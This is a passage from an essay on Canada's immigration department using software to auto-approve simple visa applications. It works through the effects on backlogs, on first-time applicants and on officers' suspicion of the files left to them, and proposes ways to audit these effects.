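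Suppose a visa office gets 10,000 applications a month. An officer needs 10 minutes for each of the 4,000 simple ones and 30 minutes for each of the other 6,000, which adds up to about 3,670 hours of work. Software that approves the simple applications removes 40% of the applications but only 18% of the work. If the office keeps all its officers, they have more time for the complicated cases. If a manager instead cuts the staff by 40% to match the drop in applications, the remaining officers can finish only 4,400 of the 6,000 complicated cases. The backlog then grows by 1,600 applications a month, all from people the software did not approve.

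IRCC says it uses the tools to free officers for complex work and that its staff reductions are not linked to AI. But Das and colleagues found applicants on Reddit describing official processing times that had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. One woman was expecting a baby in November and wanted her parents with her, but officers had refused their earlier application, and a slow approval could be as useless to her as another refusal. These posts are not a representative sample and don't show that triage caused the delays, but they do show why an assessment that looks only at who gets refused can miss much of what applicants care about.

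The delays may also fall on the same people repeatedly. Someone who has visited Canada before is more likely to get a quick approval, and each new visit adds to the travel record that speeds up her next application. A first-time applicant starts in the slower queue even if she is honest.

Another risk is that officers become suspicious of the applicants whose files they review. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants do not qualify. An officer who handled every kind of file would refuse one in five. After the software has approved 4,000 easy cases, she would refuse one in three, because the same 2,000 refusals come from the remaining 6,000 files. She could start expecting problems even without seeing a risk score, because she knows the easy files have been removed. IRCC trains its officers that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse, which suggests that the department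 takes this risk seriously.

IRCC uses another tool to look for patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud, and staff use those patterns to choose applications for extra checks. The department says it does not show the tool's results directly to the officers who decide, so that nobody refuses an application just because software flagged it. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file flagged as high-risk. She points to internal figures suggesting that they spend under two minutes on each visitor application. In thousands of cases, she has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times. Flags may seldom affect decisions, or officers may seldom write them down, and applicants have no way to find out which.

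The rule of automating only favourable decisions is also harder to apply when decisions are not a simple yes or no. When Australia's aged care algorithm grants someone the third level of funding, it also refuses her the fourth. An automatic approval can harm the person who receives it if the agency later decides it was a mistake and demands the money back. A government following the rule would have to decide whether a partial award counts as favourable, and who bears the cost of a wrong payment.

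IRCC could learn more about how suspicious its officers are from the approved files it already sends them for full review. If officers did not know which files these were, the department could measure how often they refuse people the software had found eligible. A high rate would mean that either the software is too lenient or the officers are too suspicious. A second group of officers could help show which by reading the same files mixed in with ordinary simple ones.
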